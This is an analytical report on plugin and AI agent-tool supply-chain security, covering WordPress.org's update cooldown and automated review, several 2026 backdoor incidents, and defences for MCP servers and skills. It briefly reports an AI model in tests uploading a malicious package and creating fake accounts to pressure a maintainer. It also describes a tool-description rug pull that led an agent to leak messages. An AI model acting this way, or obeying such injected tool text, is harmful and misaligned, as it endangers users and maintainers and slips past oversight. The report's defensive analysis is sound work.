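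Control can also pass without a sale. In 2018 the maintainer of event-stream, an npm package with millions of weekly downloads, handed it to a volunteer who added code to steal Bitcoin, according to InfoQ. Many local MCP servers are also npm packages, and a user who launches the latest version each time would start running a new maintainer's code without being told.

Remote connectors have one advantage over plugins because they work only while the application keeps using the token the user approved, whereas a plugin keeps its access to a site until the owner removes it. After a sale, the application could suspend the connector until each user had seen who now runs it and signed in again. ianatkins asked for something similar in 2020, for plugins that collect users' data. People click through consent screens they see all the time, but they might read this one because companies rarely change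 hands.

These checks do not stop attackers who win the trust of a project's maintainers and get harmful code accepted. One attacker did this over two years with XZ Utils, a widely used Linux component, in an attack discovered in 2024. AI agents may make such campaigns easier. In tests during 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public repository, according to Anthropic. It also submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, according to the UK AI Security Institute. Directories should therefore give little weight to praise or requests from accounts with no history, particularly when several of them support the same change.

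## Checking and delaying updates before users receive them

An attacker who has bought or stolen a publisher's account still has to get a new version to users. For most of its history, WordPress.org did nothing to slow this down. Since June 2026 it has imposed a cooldown, a fixed wait between the publication of a version and its distribution to users. Since September it has also run a release review, a check on each new version of an already listed plugin that can block its release. These measures have kept two backdoors from reaching sites, but they also delay fixes for known flaws.

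### From immediate release to a six-hour wait

WordPress.org had stopped releases before, but only in an emergency. During the password thefts of June 2024, it paused further plugin releases while it dealt with the accounts most likely to be affected and contacted the remaining authors, according to a statement that Wordfence published.

The permanent delay started as an option for cautious developers. *Phased releases and roll-outs of plugins* (dd32, 2025) describes a setting that held back automatic installation of a new version for its first 24 hours, while still letting site owners install it by hand. Only plugins that used release confirmation could use the setting, which went live on 11 August 2025, according to webhosting.today's *Protect The Shire*. It gave an honest developer a day in which users who updated by hand might find a bug before the version reached everyone else. It didn't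 protect against an attacker, because whoever published the release decided whether to delay it.

While WordPress.org was designing the option to delay updates, a commenter called bradshawtm objected in the *Phased releases and roll-outs of plugins* discussion that plugin authors needed a way to get security fixes to all users at once, since an extra 24 hours would help attackers. In the same discussion, azaozz replied that authors would choose the delay separately for each release. That answered the objection until 5 June 2026, when WordPress.org made the delay the default for every release.

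| Date | Length of the wait | What has to wait |
|---|---|---|
| Before August 2025 | None | Nothing |
| 11 August 2025 | 24 hours, if the publisher chooses it | Automatic updates |
| 5 June 2026 | Up to 24 hours, for every release | Automatic updates; by July, also the dashboard's update button |
| 16 July 2026 | About 6 hours | Automatic updates and the update button |
| 9 September 2026 | 6 hours, or until the publisher resolves the problem if the review blocks the release | Automatic updates and the update button |

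The WordPress Plugins Team confirms that the cooldown also covers one-click updates from the dashboard, the usual way to update by hand. Owners who want a new version immediately have to download it from the directory, or delete the plugin and install it again. Early accounts of the June change, which said that owners who updated by hand would still get new versions immediately, are out of date on this point.

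Patchstack dated the change to six hours by measuring the wait from outside. Rafaela (2026), in *Protect The Shire solves one problem, but risks making another worse*, reports that the daily median was between 24.2 and 24.5 hours until 15 July and between 6.6 and 6.8 hours from the next day. In September the WordPress Plugins Team said the wait was "currently" six hours. In *Protect The Shire*, Mullenweg expected that it could eventually shrink to minutes.

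### What happens when the review blocks a release

During the cooldown, several AI models and Jetpack Scan, a malware scanner, examine the changes in the new version. WordPress.org cross-checks their results and combines them into findings, each with a risk score. If the highest score is below a threshold, the release goes out at the end of the cooldown and the publisher is not notified. If the highest score reaches the threshold, WordPress.org blocks the release as soon as the review finishes and emails everyone who can push code to the plugin. The email lists each finding with its score, a short summary and the file and line concerned.

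A block is much milder than a closure, in which a directory stops offering a plugin. According to *Automated Security Review*, WordPress.org's guide for plugin authors, the plugin stays in the directory and sites continue to receive the previous version. WordPress.org withholds only the flagged version, and continues to withhold it after the cooldown ends. The publisher can fix the problem and release another version, which goes through its own review and cooldown.

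A publisher who thinks the finding is wrong can reply to the email and explain why. If the team agrees, it can unblock the version. But the team warns that it has a lot of reviews to do, and that publishing a fixed version is almost always faster than waiting for a reply.

WordPress.org describes its false positives as "low, but not zero" without giving a rate, and appeals may be a poor way to estimate one. A developer with an impatient customer will often rewrite a harmless line of code to satisfy the scanner instead of appealing, so the number of successful appeals would be well below the number of false alarms. A directory that wants to know how often it blocks harmless releases should have a person check a random sample of blocked releases, including those that publishers changed without appealing.

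Even a low rate of false alarms could create a lot of work. Patchstack observed hundreds of releases a day. If there were 500 and the review wrongly blocked 1% of them (both figures are invented), it would affect about 150 honest publishers a month. At 5%, it would affect 750, and if they all appealed, the team would have a quarter as many appeals to consider as first reviews it completed in its record month. WordPress.org has some protection that the skill scanners lack because it scores risk, not intent. A block on an accidental flaw is therefore still useful, and an honest publisher can usually get past a false alarm with a small edit.

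The detailed email gives an honest developer the file and line they need, but it would give the same information to a hostile owner, such as the buyer of the Essential Plugin collection. If a release appears to contain a deliberate backdoor, a person should therefore review the account before any later version goes out, even one that scores well.

WordPress.org emails the publisher about a hold but doesn't tell site owners, whose dashboards keep offering the old version as the newest. Robertson (2026), in *What could site owners do when WordPress.org cut off updates?*, accepts that a hold can stop a dangerous release, but argues that owners need to know which version they are being offered and who can review the decision. Robertson works for a competitor of the hosting company WP Engine and helps steer FAIR, an alternative system for distributing WordPress software, so she is not neutral.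 Still, her concern has precedents. In September 2024, WordPress.org cut WP Engine off from its services, and sites using the free version of the plugin Advanced Custom Fields could later receive a different plugin through a routine update. Neither was a security hold like those described here, but both show how much power the operator of an update service has. A public log of blocked versions, with reasons published once it is safe, would let outsiders check that a directory uses security holds only for security.

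### The backdoor of 28 July 2026

The first known test of the cooldown came before blocking was automatic. At 08:42 US Eastern time on 28 July, someone added a backdoor to Advanced Responsive Video Embedder. The backdoor let anyone who knew a particular token log in as an administrator. Wordfence's AI agent, PRISM, reported it at 10:33. Within ten minutes, Wordfence staff had confirmed that it worked and notified the WordPress.org plugin team, which closed the plugin at 11:09.

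WordPress.org's own review had also detected the backdoor and given it a high risk score, but at that time a high score did not stop a release. Someone on the WordPress Plugins Team had to act on it, and the team closed the plugin 26 minutes after Wordfence's message. The team concluded that a high-risk result should stop distribution even when nobody is available to respond, and announced automatic blocking six weeks later.

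The cooldown kept the release away from existing sites for 147 minutes, until Wordfence's report got the plugin closed. A six-hour cooldown would have had about three and a half hours left. Without the report, someone on the team might or might not have noticed the high score before the cooldown ended. Rafaela is right that nobody can prove the cooldown made the difference, since the team might also have acted quickly without it. But if the release had gone out immediately, even this quick response would have been too late for many sites.

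WordPress sites normally check for updates every 12 hours, and 147 minutes is about a fifth of that. If the checks were spread evenly through the day and all of the plugin's 20,000 sites installed updates automatically, about 4,000 would have received the backdoor before the plugin closed. This is a rough illustration, not an estimate of what would have happened, because many owners leave automatic updates off. If only a third had them on, the figure would be nearer 1,400. Speed matters because, with checks spread evenly, six hours of distribution would reach half of all sites with automatic updates. Attackers had roughly that long on Smart Slider 3 Pro's own update server.

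The cooldown probably didn't protect new users. Patchstack found that it delays only the update service, and that a new version can be downloaded almost as soon as the developer marks it as ready. In one case, a fresh installation received a newer version than the dashboard was offering to existing users. If that is how the directory generally works, anyone who installed the video plugin for the first time that morning may have got the backdoor. A directory can avoid this by giving new users the previous version until the cooldown ends.

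Wordfence told all users to uninstall the plugin. In a comment under Wordfence's article, the plugin's developer thanked the company for catching the backdoor but objected that this advice spread fear about a release that had never reached users. Wordfence replied that it recommends removing any closed plugin, and that people who had updated by hand or through third parties could have been affected. The developer has a point, since Wordfence's article reported that the release had not been distributed but also recommended treating every site with the affected version as potentially compromised. Few owners would have known which version they had. When a hold stops a malicious release, the directory should quickly announce that existing users are safe. Otherwise, the publisher's reputation suffers much of the damage that a successful attack would have caused.

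### The six plugins of 22 November 2026

By November, WordPress.org could block a release without waiting for a person. An attack on the French publisher WP Connect tested this on a Sunday, when its staff were presumably not at work. Seguridad en Wordpress' *Backdoor en seis plugins de WP connect* (2026) dates the malicious releases to between 16:30 and 17:40 US Eastern time, which was late evening in France. Lazzaroni's *WP Connect* (2026) counts nine versions across six plugins, including four versions of one plugin in less than half an hour. Each contained the same remote-control module, which could run commands, steal password hashes and install further backdoors.

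WordPress.org held back all nine versions, and the team closed the six plugins that night. None of the about 3,600 sites running the plugins is known to have received a malicious version through the update service.

Credit is harder to divide here than in July. Seguridad en Wordpress credits both the cooldown and the automated reviewer, while The Hacker News reports that the plugin team detected and blocked the threat. Wordfence's PRISM also flagged the backdoor, and the plugin team says the publisher reported that its account had been compromised. The exact time of the closure is unclear, so the cooldown alone might have lasted until then, or the automatic block might have been essential.

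These two cases are good evidence that the system can stop a crude attack on a small plugin, but weaker evidence that it can stop more careful attackers. The July code contained a fixed master token, and the November code openly ran whatever a remote server sent. A malware scanner ought to recognise both. Nobody can yet count the malicious releases that have passed the review, because an attack that got through would enter the record only when somebody found it.

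### What waiting costs when the update is a fix

A fix for a known flaw waits in the same queue as other updates. In June a developer quoted by Search Engine Journal asked what would happen to urgent bug fixes, and pointed out that it would be hard to release a plugin's free and paid versions at the same time. Others welcomed the change, and one asked for a way to scan code before submitting it.

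Critics most often cite Patchstack's figure of five hours, described as the median time to mass exploitation. The figure is easy to misread. It measures the time from when Patchstack publishes a flaw and sends its customers a protection rule to the first attempt to exploit the flaw that it detects on their sites. It covers the most heavily attacked flaws published in 2025, which accounted for about 95% of the exploitation activity Patchstack observed that year. Attackers tried to exploit about half of the high-impact flaws within 24 hours.

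Patchstack's five-hour figure is a median that weights each flaw by how much attackers used it. Take five invented flaws that were first attacked after 2, 4, 30, 100 and 400 hours. The ordinary median is 30 hours. But if the first two drew 40% and 25% of all attacks, the weighted median is 4 hours, because together they account for more than half of the attacks. Patchstack's result means that the flaws attackers use most are usually attacked within hours. It doesn't mean that half of all flaws are attacked within five hours, or that a given site will be attacked that soon. The result also depends on what happens to Patchstack's own customers, and the company has a commercial interest in it.

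Even so, it is a serious problem for a six-hour wait. If the flaw is published when the fix is released, and sites' checks are again assumed to be evenly spread, about 42% of sites with automatic updates would have the fix after five hours without a cooldown, compared with none under the cooldown. The average site would get the fix after 12 hours instead of six. Companies that manage hundreds of sites lose more, because they often had tools to install urgent fixes within minutes. Those tools rely on the same update service, so they now wait as well.

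In July, Patchstack found no special treatment for security fixes, which waited as long as routine releases did. Over 17 days it counted 81 releases that fixed publicly listed flaws, 49 under the 24-hour wait and 32 under the shorter one. Thirty of the fixed flaws scored at least 7 on the standard ten-point severity scale, and nine of those scored 9 or more. In one case, the directory page for the email plugin AcyMailing showed a version fixing a flaw that let strangers query a site's database, while the update service was still supplying the vulnerable version. Under WordPress.org's later guidance, every release goes through the same review during its cooldown, and the guidance describes no faster route for fixes.

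The 81 releases belonged to 79 plugins with about 9.9 million installations in total. Rafaela compares this with the video plugin's 20,000 installations and calls the benefit of the hold "a rounding error" beside the exposure it creates. The comparison is unfair because every site that received the backdoor would have been open to an attacker, whereas a site waiting for a fix is harmed only if someone attacks it during those hours. Patchstack looked for exploitation during the waits and found none. Its 9.9 million figure also counts installations of the plugins, not vulnerable sites, as Rafaela acknowledges.

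A fairer test is how many break-ins during the wait would cancel out the benefit. The period from 5 June to 22 November was ten times as long as Patchstack's 17 days, so at the same pace sites would have waited for a fix about 99 million times. The two interceptions protected at most about 7,600 sites, counting 4,000 for the video plugin and all 3,600 for WP Connect. On these figures, the cooldown did more harm than good if more than about one wait in 13,000 led to a break-in that an immediate fix would have prevented. That threshold is low, and Patchstack's finding of no exploitation covers only a few weeks and the attacks it could see.

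But the sum leaves out large attacks, which may matter most. If the July backdoor had been in a plugin with a million sites, immediate distribution could have carried it to about 200,000 of them in 147 minutes. The strongest reason to keep the cooldown is to prevent an attack of that size, even if one is unlikely. Delaying the fix for a major flaw in a popular plugin could do just as much harm, so a directory should try to hold back attacks while releasing fixes sooner.

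### When the flaw becomes public

The harm from the wait depends on when attackers learn of the flaw. Researchers usually report a flaw privately, and the publisher prepares a fix before anyone announces it. If the announcement comes after the cooldown, sites can start updating before most attackers know about the flaw. If it comes with the release, sites wait six hours for the fix while the flaw is public. Patchstack found that 46% of the flaws it published in 2025 had no fix by the time of disclosure. Sites with those plugins were already exposed, presumably often for days or weeks, and the cooldown adds a few hours.

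Security companies could therefore reduce the risk from the wait by delaying their announcements until the update service has the fix. Some risk would remain, because WordPress.org's code repositories are public and an attacker can compare the new version with the old one. After Patchstack disclosed a critical flaw in the WordPress core program in July, it saw attacks 90 minutes after the fixed version came out and three hours after the developers had committed the fix. The core program doesn't have a cooldown and runs on far more sites than any plugin, so attackers probably moved faster than usual. But with a six-hour wait from the commit, sites would still have been three hours from getting the fix when those attacks began.

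A directory could keep new code private during the cooldown, but then outsiders could not check it for backdoors. Wordfence found the July backdoor within two hours of its publication. A new directory could instead share unreleased versions privately with a few security companies. This would preserve much of the benefit of outside review, but those companies would learn of every flaw early and would need to be trustworthy.

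Rafaela suggests exempting confirmed security fixes from the hold or giving them a faster review. The faster review is better, because attackers would label their own releases as security fixes if that let them skip the wait. The request for a faster review should come from someone who already knows about the flaw, such as the plugin team or the company that coordinated the report, and the release should still have to pass the automated review. WordPress.org could then distribute the fix as soon as it passed, while routine releases waited the full six hours so outsiders could inspect them. A dishonest publisher could still put a backdoor in a real fix, so the review would need to examine the whole change as well as check that the flaw was fixed.

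### Backdoors that stay dormant

Delaying an update protects users only if someone discovers the problem before the delay ends. The Essential Plugin backdoor went unused for eight months, so a delay of six or 24 hours would not have exposed it through its effects. Someone would have had to find it during the delay by reading the code.

WordPress.org's cooldown depends more on such reading than the optional delay did. Under the 2025 arrangement, owners who updated by hand ran a new version while others waited, and could report problems. Now nearly all existing users wait together, so hardly anyone runs the version on a real site before it goes to everyone, and the cooldown is unlikely to expose problems that only appear in use. After the cooldown, a directory could send each release to a small share of sites first and pause if they report errors. This would catch some careless malware as well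 as ordinary bugs, but a backdoor that did nothing for eight months would still reach everyone.

The automated review is a better defence against dormant code, but it examines the changes in each release. If it had existed in August 2025, when the buyer added the Essential Plugin backdoor, it would have had a good chance to detect it. It would not have examined the backdoor again in a later release that left those lines unchanged. A directory therefore needs to rescan everything it already lists, particularly when its scanners improve. Mullenweg says he aims to secure all 78,000 plugins and themes, which would require work on old code as well as new releases.

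### Holding updates to agent tools

The agent tool directories differ in how much of this they could copy, mainly because some of them never handle the tool's code. Anthropic's directory comes closest. For bundles of skills and local servers, it keeps serving the old version when new files fail its scan, much as WordPress.org does when it blocks an update. ClawHub also scans skills before publication. It is unclear whether either directory also holds a version that passes its scan for a fixed period before releasing it, as WordPress.org does.

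The official MCP Registry can't hold back a server's code because it doesn't host any. For a local server, the delay has to happen at the package service, such as npm, or on the user's side. A company can delay updates itself by setting its agents to run a specific version and moving to a new one only after it has been public for some days. This wouldn't work with configurations that fetch the latest version at every launch.

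A longer wait is probably easier to justify for skills and local servers than for plugins. Attackers can find vulnerable WordPress sites by scanning the web, but they usually can't find a skill on someone's laptop that way, so a fix that arrives a day late is less likely to come after an attack. The exceptions are MCP servers reachable from the internet, which OX Security counted in the thousands. Those need fixes quickly, as plugins do.

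Remote servers are the hardest case because their changes bypass the directory. The AI application could still hold back part of a change by keeping a copy of each tool's approved description and schema, and withholding any new tool or rewritten description from the model until it has been reviewed. PromptArmor recorded roughly 25 rewritten descriptions a day on Claude and ChatGPT, far fewer than the releases WordPress.org scans.

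This would stop a publisher from adding a new instruction for the model to a tool description unnoticed, but not from changing what the tool does with the data it receives. A publisher could make a tool copy users' emails, as happened with postmark-mcp, without changing its description. The hold could also break legitimate tools, since a server might reject calls that use the old schema. To prevent that, publishers would have to keep the old version of a tool running until the application approves the new one, as many companies already do when they change services that other programs depend on.

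## Code and content that never pass through the directory

WordPress.org can hold back a new version of a plugin only if the files pass through its servers. Many plugins also receive code or data directly from their publishers, and in 2026 attackers repeatedly used these channels. They put backdoors into paid plugins on publishers' update servers, altered scripts that plugins load from a publisher's network, and planted hostile text in a feed that plugins displayed, without changing the plugins themselves. Remote agent tools send nearly everything directly to the model, so even less passes through their directories than through WordPress.org.

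### Publishers' own update servers

ShapedPlugin makes plugins for product sliders, customer testimonials and similar page elements. Its free versions are on WordPress.org, but sites with a paid "Pro" version get updates from the company's own system. According to ShapedPlugin's *Security Advisory* (2026), someone broke into that system and, on or around 16 May 2026, released a malicious version 3.2.4 of Real Testimonials Pro. The company noticed on 23 May, removed the file, cleaned its systems and released a clean version 3.2.5. On 12 June the attacker replaced the clean version with a malicious file also numbered 3.2.5. ShapedPlugin removed it on 16 June.

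A Wordfence customer exposed the second attack after noticing an infection that followed a plugin update, and told both companies on 11 June, according to Wordfence's *PSA* (2026). The next day, Wordfence downloaded a backdoored copy from the official update server. It analysed the copy and contacted ShapedPlugin on 15 June. The backdoor installed a fake plugin that hid itself from the dashboard and stole passwords and the secrets used to generate two-factor login codes.

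The file therefore wasn't removed until five days after the customer's report. When Wordfence reported the backdoor in Advanced Responsive Video Embedder in July, WordPress.org closed the plugin within 26 minutes. WordPress.org couldn't have done the same for Real Testimonials Pro, because closing the free version would not have stopped downloads from ShapedPlugin's server.

The dates also leave doubt about which copies were safe. Wordfence's customer saw the infection on 10 June, two days before the date ShapedPlugin gives for the tampering with 3.2.5. The infection may have come from 3.2.4 and gone unnoticed for weeks, but owners still have reason to be cautious about the company's assurance that sites that installed 3.2.5 before 12 June were very likely unaffected.

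ShapedPlugin's free plugins have over 400,000 active installations, according to Wordfence, but the attack did not affect the free versions. The Hacker News lists three compromised Pro plugins and reports that the company notified the customers who had downloaded them, but does not say how many there were. Wordfence believes the attacker could have altered the free plugins too, and may have avoided them because WordPress.org scans for malware. If so, stricter checks at a directory may push attackers towards publishers' servers. WordPress.org's cooldown can't have caused this attack, though, because the attack began before the cooldown was introduced.

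Digital signatures might have limited the damage. The publisher signs each release with a private key, and the installed plugin checks the signature before accepting an update. Whether this would have worked depends on when the attacker added the backdoor, and the two companies' accounts differ. ShapedPlugin says the attacker modified finished packages. If so, a signature made beforehand would no longer have matched. Wordfence suspects that the attacker got into the process that builds the packages, in which case ShapedPlugin might have signed the backdoor itself.

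Other publishers have had similar break-ins, and reports often exaggerate their reach by counting every user of the plugin. *WordPress Supply Chain Attacks* (MacDonald, 2026) describes how attackers replaced the Gravity Forms installation files on 9 and 10 July 2025. The plugin has over a million installations, but only people who downloaded the file by hand on those two days could have received the backdoor. The headline of *Smart Slider 3 Pro Update Infrastructure Compromised* (CipherWatch, 2026) gives a figure of 800,000 sites, but that is probably the whole user base, since the malicious version was available for only about six hours on 7 April 2026.

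One publisher did estimate how many customers an attack reached. WPManageNinja's *Security incident on 31 July 2026* (2026) explains that the company had moved to a new licensing system but left the old server running, and some update requests still went to it. An attacker used that server to send out altered copies of Fluent Forms Pro and Ninja Tables Pro for about five hours. The company's products run on more than 1.6 million websites, but it estimates that only about 295 customers downloaded a malicious copy. It spotted the problem the same day. Switching off the old server after the migration would have prevented the attack.

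Reverting to an earlier version may not help if the attacker controls the place where the publisher stores every version. *CVE-2026-11976* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes such a case. On 11 June 2026 the publisher of MonsterInsights Pro withdrew an infected release and reverted to an older one, which also contained the malicious file.

The attacks continued into the autumn. *Rank Math PRO WordPress Plugin Compromised in Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that hackers put malware into packages of version 3.0.123 distributed on 15 and 16 October. *Malicious Rank Math PRO Update Could Leave WordPress Sites Backdoored* (Ofonagoro, 2026) warns that affected sites may keep a backdoor even after updating.

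Paid plugins also seem to have more accidental flaws that attackers use. In 2025 Patchstack found three times as many known exploited vulnerabilities in paid components as in free ones. Its programme for the most dangerous flaws found 33 in paid components and 12 in free ones, but that comparison is unreliable because Patchstack deliberately focused on paid marketplaces that year. That focus may also have inflated the count of exploited flaws, because Patchstack is more likely to recognise attacks on flaws that somebody has reported. The figures support its view that paid code needs more scrutiny, but they don't show that a typical paid plugin is three times as dangerous.

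### Scripts loaded from a publisher's network

OptinMonster makes pop-ups and sign-up forms for websites. Much of its code is a script that each visitor's browser fetches from the company's content delivery network (CDN), a group of servers that keep copies of files close to users. TrustPulse and PushEngage, which Awesome Motive owns along with OptinMonster, work the same way. The publisher can change such a script for every site at once without releasing a new plugin version.

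On 12 June 2026 an attacker altered files that OptinMonster's CDN sent out. According to OptinMonster's *Security Incident* (2026), the attacker used a known flaw in UpdraftPlus, another WordPress plugin, to enter the server that hosted OptinMonster's marketing website. That server stored a key to the company's CDN account, which let the attacker change the files. OptinMonster says that its source code and application servers were untouched. A directory would not have detected the attack by inspecting the OptinMonster plugin's code.

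The altered script did nothing to ordinary visitors. When a logged-in administrator opened a page that loaded it, the script used that person's session to create a new administrator account and install a hidden backdoor. The security company Sansec discovered the attack and published a warning the next day, more than a day before Awesome Motive's public notices.

The 1.2 million in Sansec's *OptinMonster supply chain attack hits 1.2 million sites* (2026) is the number of sites that use the three plugins, not the number infected. A site was at risk only if an administrator visited it during the attack. Sansec also reports that Patchstack blocked 271 attempts to create administrator accounts on 13 sites on 14 and 15 June. These attempts show that the attack worked as described, but they cover only sites that Patchstack protects, so they can't be used to estimate the total.

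Accounts of how long the attack lasted differ too. The Hacker News (2026) reports that OptinMonster and TrustPulse served the malicious code for only about 25 minutes. Sansec's timeline lists a first sighting at 22:17 UTC and shows the code still there at 22:42. The 25 minutes between those sightings is therefore a minimum, and OptinMonster's own estimate of a few hours is more believable. Some CDN servers were still serving PushEngage's altered script on 14 June.

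Awesome Motive could have limited the attack by keeping the CDN key off the marketing server or by using a key with fewer rights. Subresource Integrity, a browser feature, would have helped even after the theft. The web page includes a fingerprint of the expected script, a short string computed from the file's contents that in practice changes whenever the file does. If the script doesn't match the fingerprint, the browser won't run it. The drawback is that the publisher must update the fingerprint on every site whenever it changes the script, so it can no longer change all sites at once. That tradeoff seems reasonable for a script that runs in administrators' browsers.

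### Data that an unchanged plugin trusts

An attacker may not need to change any code. BdThemes makes add-ons for Elementor, a popular tool for designing WordPress pages. Seven of its plugins fetched promotional banners from the company and displayed them in the dashboard. *WordPress Plugins Compromised Without a Single File Change* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that attackers gained access to the online storage behind the banner feed and replaced some of its contents.

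The attack worked because the script that displayed the banners inserted one field from the feed into the page without escaping it, that is, without converting characters that a browser would treat as code. Wordfence considers this an oversight because the script escaped the neighbouring field correctly. BdThemes introduced the flaw on 1 March 2026, and a filter the company added in May did not catch it. The script ran on every dashboard page, so malicious code in the feed could run with the rights of any administrator who logged in. The malicious code created new administrator accounts and installed a fake plugin containing a backdoor.

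*Админка открывается по ссылке без пароля* (Antipov, 2026) dates the start of the campaign to 23 June at the earliest. Wordfence received a report on 7 August and published its analysis the next day, by which time the feed was clean. The attackers may therefore have had up to six weeks. WordPress.org temporarily closed all seven plugins, one of which had 100,000 active installations according to Wordfence's *Prime Slider Addons for Elementor*. It is unclear how many sites loaded the hostile banner.

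Wordfence rated the flaw 5.4 out of 10, a medium score. That rating makes sense if the feed can be trusted, but whoever controlled the feed could take over the site. Directory operators who use such scores to decide what to fix first should also consider who can change the data a plugin receives and how well that person protects it.

WordPress.org's later release review might have flagged the unescaped field as an accidental flaw, but it could not have detected the hostile text, which went straight from BdThemes' storage to the sites. BdThemes has since tightened its releases. Dowla's *BdThemes Plugin Availability and Security Update* lists code analysis, isolated builds, hardware-based login and approval by more than one person. The code analysis could help find another unescaped field, but the other measures protect the plugin's files, which the attackers never changed. Tightening access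 to the banner storage or shipping the banners inside the plugin would have addressed this attack more directly.

Wordfence linked a domain used in the BdThemes attack to the people behind the OptinMonster attack and the July backdoor in Advanced Responsive Video Embedder. If that is right, the same attackers used a publisher's CDN, a publisher's data feed and an ordinary WordPress.org release within about two months. WordPress.org kept the release from reaching existing sites but had no way to stop the other two attacks.

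### Why remote tools are exposed by design

The text that a remote MCP server sends to an AI application bypasses the directory, as the BdThemes feed did. The BdThemes attackers needed a programming mistake to turn banner text into something that could act on a site, but someone who takes over a remote server needs no such mistake, because the model may act on whatever text it receives.

Security researchers call it a rug pull when a publisher gets a harmless tool approved and then changes it. Invariant Labs, a company that studied AI agents, demonstrated one in April 2025 with a server that offered a random fact of the day. After the user approved the tool, the server replaced the tool's description with instructions that led the agent to leak the user's messages through a separate, legitimate WhatsApp tool, whose code had not changed.

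By PromptArmor's figures, connectors change often enough that a malicious change could go unnoticed among the genuine ones. Other malicious changes would not be visible to the application at all. For example, a publisher could start keeping copies of every document a user sends for translation without changing the description or the translations.

Some skills have a weakness similar to that of OptinMonster's script. They tell the agent to fetch their latest instructions from a web page, so whoever controls the page can change what the agent does without changing the skill. A directory could require publishers to include those instructions in the skill, so that it could scan them and hold back changes.

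### Fixed versions and stored fingerprints

Any application that starts a local server with a command can keep the server on one version by naming that version in the command. This protects users from a later malicious release, but it doesn't detect a backdoor in the version they chose, and they don't get security fixes until someone changes the version in the command.

A version number doesn't identify a file, as ShapedPlugin's two copies of 3.2.5 show. A company should therefore record the fingerprint of the file it approved and refuse anything that doesn't match. The official MCP Registry requires a fingerprint for downloadable server bundles but leaves applications to check it before installation. The package service npm doesn't let publishers reuse a version number, which makes a swap like ShapedPlugin's harder for local servers that come from npm. But the fingerprint must come from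 somewhere the attacker doesn't control. WPManageNinja plans to add such checks to its updates, but they will be of little use if the same server supplies both the file and the fingerprint.

A remote server has no file to compare, but an application can store a fingerprint of each tool's approved name, description and schema and check whether they have changed. Invariant Labs built this check into mcp-scan, a free program it released in 2025, though users have to run it themselves. OpenAI's rules for publishers in late 2025 went further by locking the names, schemas and descriptions of tools in a published ChatGPT app until the publisher submitted the app for another review. Anthropic's directory has no such rule for tools added to a remote server.

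A stored fingerprint of a tool's description would have caught the change in Invariant Labs' demonstration, but not the one in postmark-mcp, whose description stayed the same. It also misses hostile text in a tool's results, because results are supposed to vary. A strict comparison will block a tool even if the only change is a corrected spelling mistake, so someone has to sort the harmless changes from the dangerous ones.

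### Asking users to approve changes

An application that notices a change can ask the user to approve the tool again. Cursor, an AI-assisted code editor, began doing this for any change to a server's configuration in July 2025, after the security company Check Point found that it kept trusting a local server even if someone later changed the command that started it. Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, also asks users to confirm that they trust a server when its configuration changes. These checks cover the settings on the user's computer, so they don't detect when a remote server rewrites its descriptions, which it can do while keeping the same address.

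Frequent warnings lead users to click through carelessly, so an application should interrupt them only when a tool gains a new power, such as the ability to send or delete something, and should show exactly what has changed. In a company, the approval request should go to whoever manages the agents. No one can review a change that the server doesn't reveal.

### Signed releases

Signatures prove that the holder of a particular key approved a file and that nobody has altered it since. They are most useful when an attacker controls only the server that distributes the file, as in the WPManageNinja attack. They don't help if the attacker has the signing key or controls the build process, or if the publisher is dishonest. The developer of postmark-mcp could have signed every release, including the one that stole email.

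MacDonald argues that signatures had already failed in the Gravity Forms attack and two others, because customers received the backdoors with "a valid vendor signature". However, MacDonald documents only that the files travelled over an encrypted connection from the publishers' real servers. Such a connection proves which server sent a file, but an attacker who controls the server can send files over it too. These attacks are poor evidence against signing releases with a key kept off that server.

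Some agent tools are already signed. Docker, which makes software for running programs in isolated containers, signs the servers it builds for its MCP catalog. But a signature can't show what code a remote server is running. A publisher could also sign its tool descriptions, which would reveal changes made by an intruder who didn't have the key, but a publisher who turned dishonest could sign the altered descriptions.

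### What logs can show afterwards

Logs rarely prevent the first theft, but they can help show who was affected. WPManageNinja's records showed which sites had requested an update and when, but not which copy each had received. The company therefore emailed 1,368 customers, over four times as many as it believed were affected. That was the right choice given those records, but logging each file's hash would have let the company target the warning much more precisely.

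An AI application should record the inputs and results of each tool call, along with the tool descriptions in force at the time. If a connector turns out to have been malicious for three days, the company can then find out which employees used it and what they sent. Docker's MCP Gateway, which sits between an application and its servers, can log tool calls. However, a log on the user's side doesn't record what happens inside the server. With postmark-mcp, it would have recorded a normal request to send an email, because the server added the hidden recipient afterwards. Detailed logs also collect confidential material in one place, so they need protection.

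### What central hosting gains and risks

A directory could solve part of the problem by running remote servers itself. It could then review and hold back new versions, and know which code was running at any time, much as WordPress.org does for plugin files. This would suit small tools from individual developers, but large companies are unlikely to hand over servers that connect directly to their internal systems.

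A host doesn't control what the code it hosts fetches from elsewhere. WordPress.org hosted the BdThemes plugins, but their feed still gave attackers a way in. A host would also need to restrict which outside addresses each server can contact.

The larger risk is that a single break-in at the host can affect every tool it runs. In June 2025, Smithery, a directory that also builds and hosts MCP servers, had a flaw that made this possible. Publishers supplied a settings file with their code, and Smithery's build system didn't properly check one of the settings. Researchers at the security company GitGuardian used this to read files on the build machine, where they found a credential with far more access than the job required. It gave them control over more than 3,000 hosted applications, most of them MCP servers. An attacker with the same access could have changed how those servers behaved and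 collected the keys that users sent to them. Smithery fixed the flaw within days of GitGuardian's report, and there was no sign that anyone else had used it.

In 2016 Wordfence found a flaw in WordPress.org's update server that could have let an attacker send malicious code to WordPress sites around the world. No one is known to have exploited the flaw before WordPress.org fixed it.

ShapedPlugin and WPManageNinja were no safer running their own servers, so Smithery's flaw isn't a good reason to have every publisher do the same. A central host can afford better security than most small publishers, but it has to assume that some of the code it builds is hostile. Each build should run in isolation, with credentials that work only for that one tool. If Smithery had done this, reading the files on its build machine would have exposed one publisher's server instead of thousands.

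## Repairing and removing tools already installed

Some flawed or malicious versions will reach users however well a directory reviews its listings. Usually, the publisher fixes a privately reported flaw, someone announces it, and site owners install the new version. If no fix arrives, the directory closes the plugin. WordPress.org can also issue a forced update, which pushes a new version to installed copies without the owner asking.

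### When nobody writes the fix

Repairs often stall because the plugin's publisher doesn't act. Of the flaws Patchstack disclosed in 2025, 46% had no fix before disclosure. Researchers publish unfixed flaws anyway because attackers may find them too, and site owners who know about a flaw can at least remove the plugin.

Other counts suggest that a much smaller share of flaws goes unfixed. Wordfence (2026) listed 75 vulnerabilities for the week of 13–19 July 2026, and only four had no fix. One week is a small sample, and the two companies may give developers different amounts of time before they publish. A directory would learn more from its own records of how long each publisher takes to fix a privately reported flaw.

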